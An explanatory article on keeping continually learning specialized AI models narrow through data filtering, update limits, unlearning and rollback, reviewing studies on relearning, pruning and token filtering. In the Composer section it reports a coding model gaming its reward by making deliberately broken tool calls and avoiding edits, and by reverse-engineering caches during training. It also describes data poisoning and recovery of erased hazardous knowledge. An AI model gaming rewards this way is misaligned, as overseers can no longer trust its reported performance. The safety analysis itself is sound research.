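# Keeping a Continually Learning AI System Narrow: Data Filters, Update Limits, Unlearning and Rollback

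## How a specialized system's knowledge spreads, and four places to stop it

A specialized AI system does one kind of work, such as writing software, designing proteins or reading medical scans. One argument for building such systems is that they are safer, because a model with no knowledge of virology can give little help to someone who wants to make a virus. That argument applies only to the model as released. Developers have strong commercial reasons to let a released system keep learning from its use (continual learning), and each round of further training can add knowledge from outside the original field.

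A model has *knowledge narrowness* if it performs well in its declared field and poorly outside it, even after attempts to draw out more knowledge. The retained domain is the knowledge a developer means to keep, and the excluded domain is the knowledge the system should lack. The update stream is the continuing flow of deployment data used for further training. Training a narrow model is hard because a narrow skill may need broad training data, and keeping the model narrow while it learns is a separate problem.

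### Training, release and update

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its *parameters*, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the function, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Training starts from random values. A training program runs a passage through the model, checks the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more likely. This reduces the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over the text. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6.

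*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) gives the usual order of a model's development: pretraining on an enormous collection of web text, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, then deployment. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. Along the way, the developer saves copies of all the parameters, called *checkpoints*. Loading a checkpoint restores the model exactly as it was when the copy was saved.

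AI systems usually stop learning when they are released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the standard cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the model is frozen, users get the same model that evaluators tested, and the results stay valid until the developer ships another version. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also describe current language models as largely static, which they attribute to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones.

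A frozen model, though, performs worse on text written after its training data ends. One remedy is to continue pretraining on newer text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* notes that newer web crawls inevitably overlap with older ones. The repeated material helps a general model avoid forgetting, but updating a specialized model from the open web also exposes it to the web's wide range of subjects.

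Deployment data can also reach a model without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot looks up a stored note about the user or retrieves a document. If the document turns out to be dangerous, the operator can delete it. But once training has stored the same content in the parameters, there is no file to delete, and according to the Oxford essay, nobody yet knows how to remove the content reliably. The four controls all concern learning that changes the parameters.

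Narrow knowledge differs from low capability and from limits on action. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on several separate scales, including generality (breadth of tasks) and efficacy (power to change the surroundings). AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 1 for both, yet it has complete mastery of its one game, so a narrow system can be highly capable within its domain. A Waymo self-driving car gets only 2 for generality but 4 for efficacy, because its mistakes happen on real roads. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools scores higher than the car for generality, at 3, but lower for efficacy, at 2. An operator can quickly limit what a model can do by disconnecting its web browser, but the model keeps all its knowledge.

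### One update, written out

A single round of continual learning fits on a line:

new parameters = old parameters + M × Δ(F(D))

D is a batch of data from the update stream. F is a filter that discards part of it. Δ is the change that training computes from whatever gets through. In ordinary training Δ is a small step against the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter recording how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up. M is a mask with a one for each parameter that may move and a zero for each that must stay put. A second line covers what happens before users see the result:

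served model = E(new parameters), or else an earlier audited checkpoint

E stands for erasure, which researchers call *unlearning*. It means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from the start. An *audited checkpoint* is a saved version of the model that has passed a stated set of tests and can go back into service unchanged.

The formula shows where each control gets its grip. A data filter acts on D, before any learning has happened, and depends on someone recognizing unwanted material when it arrives. An update limit acts through M, and it can do some good even when the filter misses something, provided the frozen parameters are the ones that matter. Erasure works on the outcome, after the knowledge is already in. Rollback leaves the faulty parameters alone and replaces the whole model, so it also throws away everything useful learned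 since the audit. (Some regulators come at the same problem from the other end and let a developer declare planned changes in advance.)

The old parameters on the right-hand side are the new parameters from the previous round, so whatever gets past the controls in one round carries into the next. A leak too small to notice in one update can add up over hundreds of updates.

### Composer, updated every five hours

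Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, has run a loop of this kind on a commercial product. Its model Composer reads and edits files, runs commands and answers questions about a codebase. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on live use, producing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, and adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions with a set of evaluations, including its own benchmark CursorBench, and deploys it if the results are good.

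Composer 1.5 improved modestly in A/B tests, which compare versions on live users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or error ranges and reports no measurements outside coding.

The same post describes two ways Composer learned to collect reward without doing the work. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. Part of the reward also came from the edits the model made. Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not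 be penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

The broken-call episode is relevant to filtering an update stream because the rule that discarded invalid calls was itself a filter. It was installed for ordinary housekeeping, and the model learned to exploit it during the product's normal operation. A filter that removes material about an excluded domain would be part of the same training loop. A model might learn to evade a topic filter in the same way, but this is a guess, since Cursor's case concerned the form of the output and not its subject.

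Cursor's published loop leaves most of the formula's controls unused. Training can change every parameter, so M is all ones, and the post describes no erasure step. The evaluation before release decides which version users get, but it tests for regressions, and the only suite the post names consists of coding tasks. If Composer somehow learned a good deal of chemistry, that evaluation would not flag it as a fault. Cursor never promised to keep chemistry out of the model, so this is not a criticism of the company.

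A slower, more thorough audit could also make the training data outdated. Cursor wants each batch of data to come from the same version of the model it is about to train, because the reward signal is noisy and stale data makes the problem worse. A five-hour cycle keeps the match nearly exact. If a safety audit took a week, the developer would have to pause training for that week or train on reactions to an older version of the model.

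Composer also shows that a narrow product can have broad knowledge. Cursor built Composer 2, the successor to the tested version, on Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a mix of data dominated by code, during which the loss on Cursor's own codebase fell steadily, followed by reinforcement learning on the full parameter set. *Introducing Composer 2.5* names the same starting checkpoint. This kind of specialization adds to what the base model knows and removes rather little. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined general models from the Qwen family that further pretraining had turned into coding and mathematics specialists. It found low to moderate forgetting of earlier knowledge, with less in larger models. It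 seems safe to infer that Composer 2 still holds most of what Kimi K2.5 knew about medicine or history.

Since then, the product line has broadened on purpose. Cursor announced in August that it had become part of SpaceX (Cursor, 2026). According to its *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist but chose a wider mix of data for the next model, including research papers and science tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* lists benchmark results in legal work and clinical reasoning as well as software. The coding tool is now called Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported at the end of November in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. A technical control can stop knowledge from spreading by accident, but it can't stop an owner who decides that a broader product will sell better.

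### CodeBot, a thought experiment

No public measurement shows a deployed system's knowledge spreading beyond its field through use. The Oxford essay gives the clearest description of how this could happen, in a thought experiment about CodeBot, a coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and has limited ability to help exploit known software flaws. Some of its users are security researchers, who discuss vulnerabilities as part of their work. CodeBot is updated on their conversations, and over six months it becomes more knowledgeable about exploitation techniques. Nobody attacked it or intended the change, but the original capability evaluation no longer describes the model. In a companion scenario from the essay, users push back on refusals, usually for honest reasons,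 and CodeBot gradually refuses less. This second scenario changes what CodeBot is willing to do. Narrowness, as used here, depends on what a model knows, so a model that knows how to write an exploit is not narrow even if it declines to write one.

CodeBot's data is hard to filter because security is part of programming. Discussion of a buffer overflow (a memory error that attackers can exploit) belongs to the retained domain when the aim is to fix it, but a reader may learn from the same paragraph how to exploit it.

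An update like Composer's would probably carry knowledge from users into the model less directly than CodeBot's story suggests. Reinforcement learning rewards what the model wrote and does not train it to reproduce what the user wrote. Some researchers argue that it mainly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do. Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 reviews that argument and offers evidence against its strong form. The model's success rate rose even when it had many attempts at each problem, which suggests that training widened the range of problems it could solve. Interactions can also enter training as plain text. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data capturing how users work with code and tools. If such a record contains a security researcher's explanation and the model is trained to predict that text, the model can learn from the explanation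 directly.

One observation from real training is suggestive, though it comes from artificial tasks rather than from users. While practising on exercises that asked it to rebuild deleted features, Composer 2.5 found a leftover Python cache and reverse-engineered its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another exercise, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. Cursor reported both as reward gaming, but they also show the model using reverse-engineering skills during training for ordinary software work. It is unclear from Cursor's account whether training taught the model these skills or only gave it a reason to use them.

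### Accidental spread and deliberate retraining

CodeBot's operator can address accidental spread because it runs the training loop. Every batch passes through the operator's filter, every update passes through its mask, and no version reaches users until the operator releases it. An adversary with a stolen copy of the weights can bypass these controls and choose the data, step size and length of training to bring back the excluded knowledge. The only protection left is how much work the recovery takes. Malicious users fall between these two cases, because they intend harm but still have to go through the update stream. Goemans and colleagues mention data poisoning, in which such users feed a continually learning model material chosen to push it towards unsafe behaviour.

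*Relearning* is the return of filtered or erased knowledge through further training, whether intended or not. Evidence suggests that erased knowledge can return even without a determined attacker. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the accidental case precisely. A model that has unlearned a set of facts is fine-tuned on harmless data that shares no example with those facts. A model that had never seen the facts should not learn them from this data, but unlearned models tend to recover them.

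*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) shows that a small amount of further training can restore unlearned knowledge. It tested versions of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, from which three unlearning methods had removed hazardous biology knowledge. The experiments fine-tuned these versions on ordinary Wikipedia text for 200 steps, with eight text samples in each step. For the two older methods, scores on WMDP, a set of test questions about knowledge useful for weapons, returned to where they had been before unlearning. The paper's own method was more resistant to the Wikipedia text but did not withstand training on related documents. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that harmless data weakened unlearning in every case tested, and weakened it more when the data overlapped with the erased material. The data a specialized system keeps learning from will often overlap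 in this way, because developers tend to exclude dangerous topics that are closely related to a useful field.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, compared two kinds of small chess models. Some had never received a training signal for getting the king out of check, while others had learned the skill and then had it removed by gradient ascent, which is training run backwards to raise the loss on that skill. Both kinds then resumed training, still without any signal for replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models that had unlearned the skill put 81–91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes, while that share changed by less than three percentage points in the others. Some updates can therefore undo unlearning without containing any examples of the erased skill, whereas a gap left by filtering mostly remains until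 relevant data arrives.

### Measuring narrowness

The obvious first measurement is loss on the excluded domain, which is the model's average prediction error on held-out text from that domain. This takes little enough compute to repeat after every update. But a high loss means little by itself, because a poor model has a high loss on everything. Marosi and Antal therefore compare models at equal *background loss*, meaning equal error on text outside the excluded domain, so that the remaining difference is due to the missing data.

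High loss still leaves open how long the ignorance will last. *Recovery cost* addresses that: the training steps, tokens, computation or money needed to bring the excluded knowledge back to the level of an unrestricted model. Marosi and Antal express a close relative of it as a ratio:

relative cost = tokens the restricted model needs to reach a set level ÷ tokens a same-sized model needs to reach it from a random start

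Their largest test of a whole domain used a 7-billion-parameter model and web text from which a filter had removed 97% of the documents containing the programming language Rust. At equal background loss, the filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. On 212 small programming tasks, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, against 45% for the unfiltered model. By the first kind of measurement, the filter had worked fairly well. The filtered model then continued training on unfiltered text, about 0.2% of which was Rust. It closed half of the accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After further training equal to 13% of its training tokens, 37% of its attempts compiled, against 41% for the unfiltered model.

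The model in that experiment regained Rust without anyone intending to teach it, because the stream contained a little Rust and the model was by then good at processing code in general. The stream was a fixed web corpus, so applying the result to a deployed product is an inference, but the experiment is the closest thing to a measurement of accidental spread at this size.

For erased knowledge, the comparison also needs a model retrained without the erased facts, because some of what an unlearned model regains in fine-tuning may be new learning that any model would have picked up from the same data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gives both models the same fine-tuning and counts as failure only what the unlearned model recovers beyond the retrained one. The paper uses knowledge-graph embeddings, which are numerical representations of simple facts and the links between them, and these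 are affordable to retrain. Fully retraining a model the size of Composer just to get a reference point would be very expensive.

When a model's score on the withheld skill is near the floor, the score is a poor substitute for the recovery test. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models from 207 training runs that started with scores near the floor. The score correctly predicted which model would need less training to recover the skill in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. A better predictor, correct for 85% of pairs, was how far past the target level a same-sized model trained on the returned data would already be at the same background loss. This distance is measured in logits, a scale based on the logarithm of the odds. Each extra logit reduced the training needed for recovery about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold for strings that encode molecules.

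Two models can therefore score equally badly on an excluded domain even though one of them, the better general model, needs only a hundredth as much training to learn it. In a system that keeps learning, even if the filter works perfectly and every update contains only permitted material, the updates still improve the model in general, as intended. The training needed to recover the excluded domain can then fall from month to month while the model's score on it stays flat. To know whether the system is still narrow, an operator has to repeat the recovery test as the model improves, using a copy kept away from users.

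## When a narrow skill has to be learned from broad data

Training a model only on its own field, the obvious way to make it narrow, does not always work. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) give an example in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using a small artificial task in which they controlled exactly which skills depended on which. They also tried training a broad model and cutting it down. An operator who filters a model's updates could run into the same failure and be tempted to cut down a broad model instead.

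### A skill built from four smaller ones

The task is to compute the parity of a group of bits, which is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A network receives a string of 64 random bits and has to give the parity of certain bits in it, learning from examples which bits to include.

Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve predictions. A network that has found 15 of 16 relevant bits is still right only half the time, since the last bit flips the answer as often as not. Training relies on small improvements in the loss, and here there are almost none. Blind search is also impractical, because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose 4.

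In the version by Michaud and colleagues, called compositional multitask sparse parity, four control bits come before the string. Each control bit stands for a subtask with its own group of four bits, and the groups don't overlap. If only one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of that group (an atomic task). If all four are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 bits (the composite task). For example, if the four groups have parities 1, 0, 1 and 1, the composite answer is the parity of those four values, which is 1. A network that can already do the atomic tasks therefore only has to learn to combine four values.

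Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on an equal mix of the four atomic tasks and the composite one. Twenty-seven learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. Since only a fifth of the mixed data was composite, the typical successful network had seen at most about 40 million examples of the task itself, a fiftieth of the number seen by the networks trained on it alone.

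The likely explanation is that the first layer of neurons computes the four small parities and the second combines them. As this predicts, networks with a single hidden layer did worse. They learned more slowly and succeeded in 19 of 40 runs, or 16 of 40 when widened to match the deeper networks' parameter count. But even they learned faster from mixed data than from composite data alone, so the second layer can't be the whole explanation.

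In this experiment, the extra data that made training "broad" consisted entirely of the composite task's own components. The result therefore supports including a skill's prerequisites in the training data, but it does not show that a model must study everything.

### From parity to language models

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars can drive without being trained on web data. Later work suggests that the effect is real but depends on the data and on what the model has already learned.

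The benefit of a curriculum extends beyond simple networks to transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) tested transformers on another parity task. They needed at most about 200 examples with a curriculum of easier steps, and roughly a million without one.

How often each task appears in the data also affects the order in which a network learns skills. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, built a two-level parity task and varied how often the harder "child" tasks appeared relative to their "parents". Networks learned the parents first when the two were almost equally common, but learned most of the children directly when the children were five times as common. The paper's approximate rule is that a skill takes longer to learn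 the harder it is, given what the network can already do, and less time when a larger share of examples need it. By that rule, a filter that removes prerequisites makes the target skill harder to learn, but a large supply of examples of that skill can sometimes make up for it.

The evidence from real language models is mostly about the order in which skills are learned. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked simple tasks and combinations of them, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it, through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. In 54 of 76 cases, the combination emerged no earlier than its components. That fits the parity result, but 22 exceptions are a lot, and learning a component first doesn't prove that it was necessary for learning the combination. Showing that would require removing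 the component's data and training again.

Programming is a large enough field that its own data may supply most of what a model needs. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that adding ordinary text to code improved coding models at small training budgets but made them worse at larger scales. A developer with plenty of code and computing power may lose nothing by leaving the ordinary text out.

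### What a filtered update can leave out

The closest evidence on updates comes from *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), in which Cheng, Yin and colleagues further trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They invented biographies of fictional people and defined two component skills, which were recalling a fact stored in the parameters and reading a fact from a supplied passage. The composite skill required using both together. For example, a passage might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model would have to recall the editor's business partner.

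Training directly on composite questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of question but only 18% on questions involving relations absent from the training questions. Cheng and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning, on 12,800 composite questions, to models with different prior training. The model that had first learned both components nearly doubled its score. Models that had learned only one component failed to generalize well. Other models, which had practised a small number of composite questions, gained almost nothing. They had started with about the same score as the model with both components, so an operator could not have used scores from before the update to predict which model would improve.

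Having the component skills is not always enough to learn the full task. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models that could reliably perform every step could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest number of worked examples fixed this. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training general models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on composite tasks alone substantially improved performance on those tasks and mostly preserved or improved the component skills. Training on the components alone did not reliably help with the composites. Those models had broad pretraining, so they probably already had usable versions of the component skills.

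All this suggests a problem for data filters. A filter that admits only in-field data may block the prerequisites of a new in-field skill.

Suppose a coding assistant is trained from scratch on software alone, and its customers start writing programs that calculate when a ground station can contact a satellite. These programs belong to the retained domain, but they rely on orbital mechanics, which is mostly explained in physics texts. The filter accepts the programs and rejects the explanations. The assistant is then in the same position as the 40 networks that saw only the composite task, and it may learn to imitate the programs it has seen but fail on an unfamiliar orbit.

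An assistant built on a general model, as Composer was, would probably avoid this problem because its base model already knows the physics. The less a model knows outside its field, the more outside material its updates may need, so the problem is worst for systems that are actually narrow. None of these experiments used a live update stream, and we can only guess how often the problem would arise in practice.

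The operator could make an exception and admit a small, vetted set of physics texts. This may take little effort, but the same texts can also support an excluded skill. For example, if the satellite assistant is supposed to know nothing about missile guidance, teaching it orbital mechanics could undermine that restriction.

Marosi and Antal measured this kind of indirect help in chess. They trained models only on games without checks, then tested them on the first check in unseen games. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the move actually played first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The smallest model trained without checks put roughly half its probability on illegal moves, so it had not learned that it must answer a check. Without seeing a check in training, it had still learned a good deal about which reply to choose.

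### Cutting down a broad model

If a skill needs broad training, a developer can train the model broadly and then remove the skills it doesn't need. *Pruning* deletes parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons, and the network is then usually retrained. Pruning would be an ideal way to narrow a model if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks, each with three atomic tasks and a composite. They tried to keep one composite skill and lose the other. For each neuron they computed an ablation score:

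score = | average loss with the neuron − average loss without it |

The researchers measured the loss on the wanted skill and deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first. Some neurons mattered to both skills. In many networks, even after the heaviest pruning the wanted skill could survive, a little further training also brought back part of the unwanted one. In others, the two skills separated cleanly. Some of these networks differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

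Adding a penalty to the training objective gave better results. *Regularization* is the general name for such penalties, and this one is called group lasso:

objective = loss on the wanted skill + λ × (sum over neurons of the size of each neuron's weights)

Here "size" is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every neuron towards zero with the same force, however small its weights are, and the loss counteracts this pull only for neurons that help with the wanted skill. As a result, the wanted skill becomes concentrated in fewer neurons while the rest shrink. After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune more of the network without losing the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

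They then compared pruning with *distillation*, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On images of handwritten even digits, pruning a large network reached 97% accuracy with less data than distillation needed for a network of the same size. For the narrow language task of predicting Python files, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta, and retrained it on Python. For a given size and amount of data, pruning and retraining gave a lower loss than either distilling from an 8-billion-parameter teacher or training from scratch. Group lasso also worked on Llama, but plain pruning followed by retraining was more efficient.

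Deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well, after enough retraining, as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, which casts doubt on the idea that pruning had isolated the model's Python skill. Inaccurate relevance scores may partly explain this result. For a model this large, Michaud and colleagues used a quick estimate of the ablation score, which tracked the real score well for neurons (a correlation of 0.80) but hardly at all for the other components they pruned (0.05). They also tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment shows that pruning is an efficient way to get a small Python model, but not whether that model is narrow.

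Pruning a broad model takes less training than starting from scratch only if the broad model already exists. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed half its layers and retrained it on another 50 billion. The pruned model averaged 64.4% on eight benchmarks. A network of the same shape trained from scratch reached 60.7% with 50 billion tokens, but 66.2% with the full 250 billion. Finer pruning, which removes individual weights, still did slightly better than training from scratch on all 250 billion.

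### Does pruning remove what lies outside the field?

Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, did measure the damage outside the field. The study used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many parallel subnetworks ("experts") and only a few process each token. Jha deleted half the experts in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping those most active on data that was mostly code. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, rose by 2% on code and by 131% on general chat. The model's score stayed the same on one coding benchmark and fell by 4.5 points on another. Keeping a random half of the experts ruined the model, unlike in the Llama experiment, but Jha made that comparison without retraining.

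A loss of general chat ability is encouraging, but the domain to be excluded is often closely related to the one being kept. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) pruned a model using data from a few target languages and then tested it on others. Translation into the other languages held up about as well as translation into the targets. Pruning may therefore leave an unwanted language almost intact when an operator tries to remove it and keep another.

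Separating skills more cleanly may require designing the original training for it. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) kept only the quarter of a model's experts most relevant to a subject. Accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points in a standard model, but by only about 1 point in a model trained from the start to use a shared pool of experts within each document.

Distillation may be more useful than the efficiency comparison suggests. A pruned network keeps some of its parent's parameters, which can retain traces of unwanted knowledge, whereas a distilled student can start from random values. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) took models that had unlearned Korean or some kinds of arithmetic and distilled them into fresh networks. The students relearned the missing skills substantially more slowly than the unlearned models did. Michaud and colleagues measured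 how much data each method needed to produce a good specialist, but for a system that keeps training, it also matters how easily unwanted skills can be relearned. Distillation may be the better method on that measure, even though it is less efficient.

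## Filtering a language model's training text

Filtering unwanted text out of training should leave less knowledge to prune or erase later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on web text with and without biology that might help someone build a biological weapon. As a safer stand-in for that material, they filtered out the kind of published research that the biology questions in WMDP are based on.

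Their filter ran once, over a fixed collection of documents, whereas a filter on an update stream has to run every day on text its designers have never seen.

### A keyword list, then a classifier

The first stage searches each document for scientific terms on a list. To make the list, O'Brien and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to go through about 15,000 of the unwanted papers and extract terms that rarely appear in general text. They then dropped terms that appeared too often in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. About 92% of the web documents passed this way.

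The list takes little compute to apply, but it is crude. It contains "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase", a glowing protein that laboratories use as a marker, so it could easily flag a page about harmless lab methods.

In the second stage, a small classifier called ModernBERT, which the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read each flagged document and estimated the probability that it was unwanted. They removed documents with a probability above about 1% and kept the rest. A threshold of 50% would have removed 2% of documents from the last part of training, instead of about 5%.

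Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion from web text and then 50 billion from a mix with more science and more worked instructions. The "strong" filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.4% of the documents from the web text and 9.4% from the mix. The "weak" filter also used only the list on the web text, but added the classifier for the mix and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Using both the list and the classifier throughout required the most computation of any version, but added only 0.83% to the computation used for training.

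### What the filtered models lost

WMDP's multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model lacks knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format, in which they showed the model each question without the list of choices and compared the probability it gave to each answer.

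| Training data | Multiple choice, shortcuts removed | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

In the separate-answer format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. In multiple choice they scored about 10 points above guessing, which could be due to leftover knowledge or to shortcuts that the cleaning missed. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't seem to explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, because extra training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of both by about two points.

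The filter did little harm to general ability. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain comes from one reading-comprehension test, and I doubt that filtering itself caused it.

However, these models were fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP questions, so the filter had much less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading system.

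### Training on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the effect of filtering lasts by training the filtered models on the unwanted papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two high-end processors. The models resisted relearning the removed material throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards that were added after training.

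A second test is closer to the situation of a system that keeps learning, because most of that system's updates will be harmless. The researchers trained the models on harmless Wikipedia text, and the filtered models' scores on the unwanted biology did not change. The same training quickly defeated another safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains a small set of added parameters to scramble the model's internal activity when it reads dangerous text.

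Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens is 0.055% of what these models read in pretraining. It is also small compared with the billions of tokens that Composer's training loop collects in each cycle. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, since producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. On an update stream, however, users supply the data for free.

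In other experiments, filtered knowledge came back much sooner. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medicine out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, the model predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology articles from the Wikipedia text used to train a 254-million-parameter model, which then needed 85 million tokens to catch up. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much training it takes to restore filtered knowledge in specialized protein models.

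The first two of these figures and the *Deep Ignorance* result span a factor of several thousand, but the experiments differ in subject, model size and definition of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured prediction error on the same kind of article they trained on, so their model could improve by picking up the style of medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues asked exam questions, which require particular facts. I suspect a model relearns the style well before the facts. If so, an operator who tracks only prediction error would raise the alarm before the model had relearned the facts.

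### When the answer is in the prompt

A filtered model can still answer questions about an unwanted topic when the prompt contains the information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of unwanted papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still find an answer in a passage, a general skill that topic filters don't remove.

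Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the processing of dangerous text wherever the text comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when given the abstract. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

How much this weakness matters for misuse is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could read it without the model's help. They also see a use for the weakness. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive material for trusted users and give everyone else the model without the database.

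If a system learns from its conversations, a paper that the assistant looks up can also become training text in a later update, so the filter has to screen retrieved documents as well as what users type. Circuit breaking is not a reliable backup, because training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to weaken it. An assistant that both searches and keeps learning comes close to the combination of fine-tuning and supplied text that defeated every safeguard in the study.

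### Dropping tokens instead of documents

Dropping whole documents is wasteful when only a few sentences are unwanted. A long debugging session might include two lines on how to exploit a bug, and a document filter has to either remove the whole session or keep the exploit. Yet even short fragments can affect what a model learns. The language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English web pages that happened to contain French phrases.

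In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) propose filtering individual tokens and test two ways of doing it. In *loss masking*, the model processes the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces those tokens with a blank placeholder, so the model never processes them. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the unwanted tokens. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

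The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. The filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, depending on their severity. For the same damage to medical prediction, filtering tokens damaged biology less than filtering documents.

The advantage grew with model size. Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text after token removal only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

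Resistance to retraining improved less than those ratios might suggest, so poor performance on a subject is again not a reliable measure of how hard it is to relearn. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing removal took roughly nine times as many medical tokens as undoing document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison with models of about a billion parameters and found a factor of only 2.2, with 230,000 tokens needed to undo removal and 100,000 to undo document filtering.

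Glarou and Jaggi's own method uses the discarded documents. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered text, it takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the most clearly medical ones. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after document filtering alone, but still only 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. The method also makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful, because the model may be trained to predict badly on useful documents that the filter discarded by mistake.

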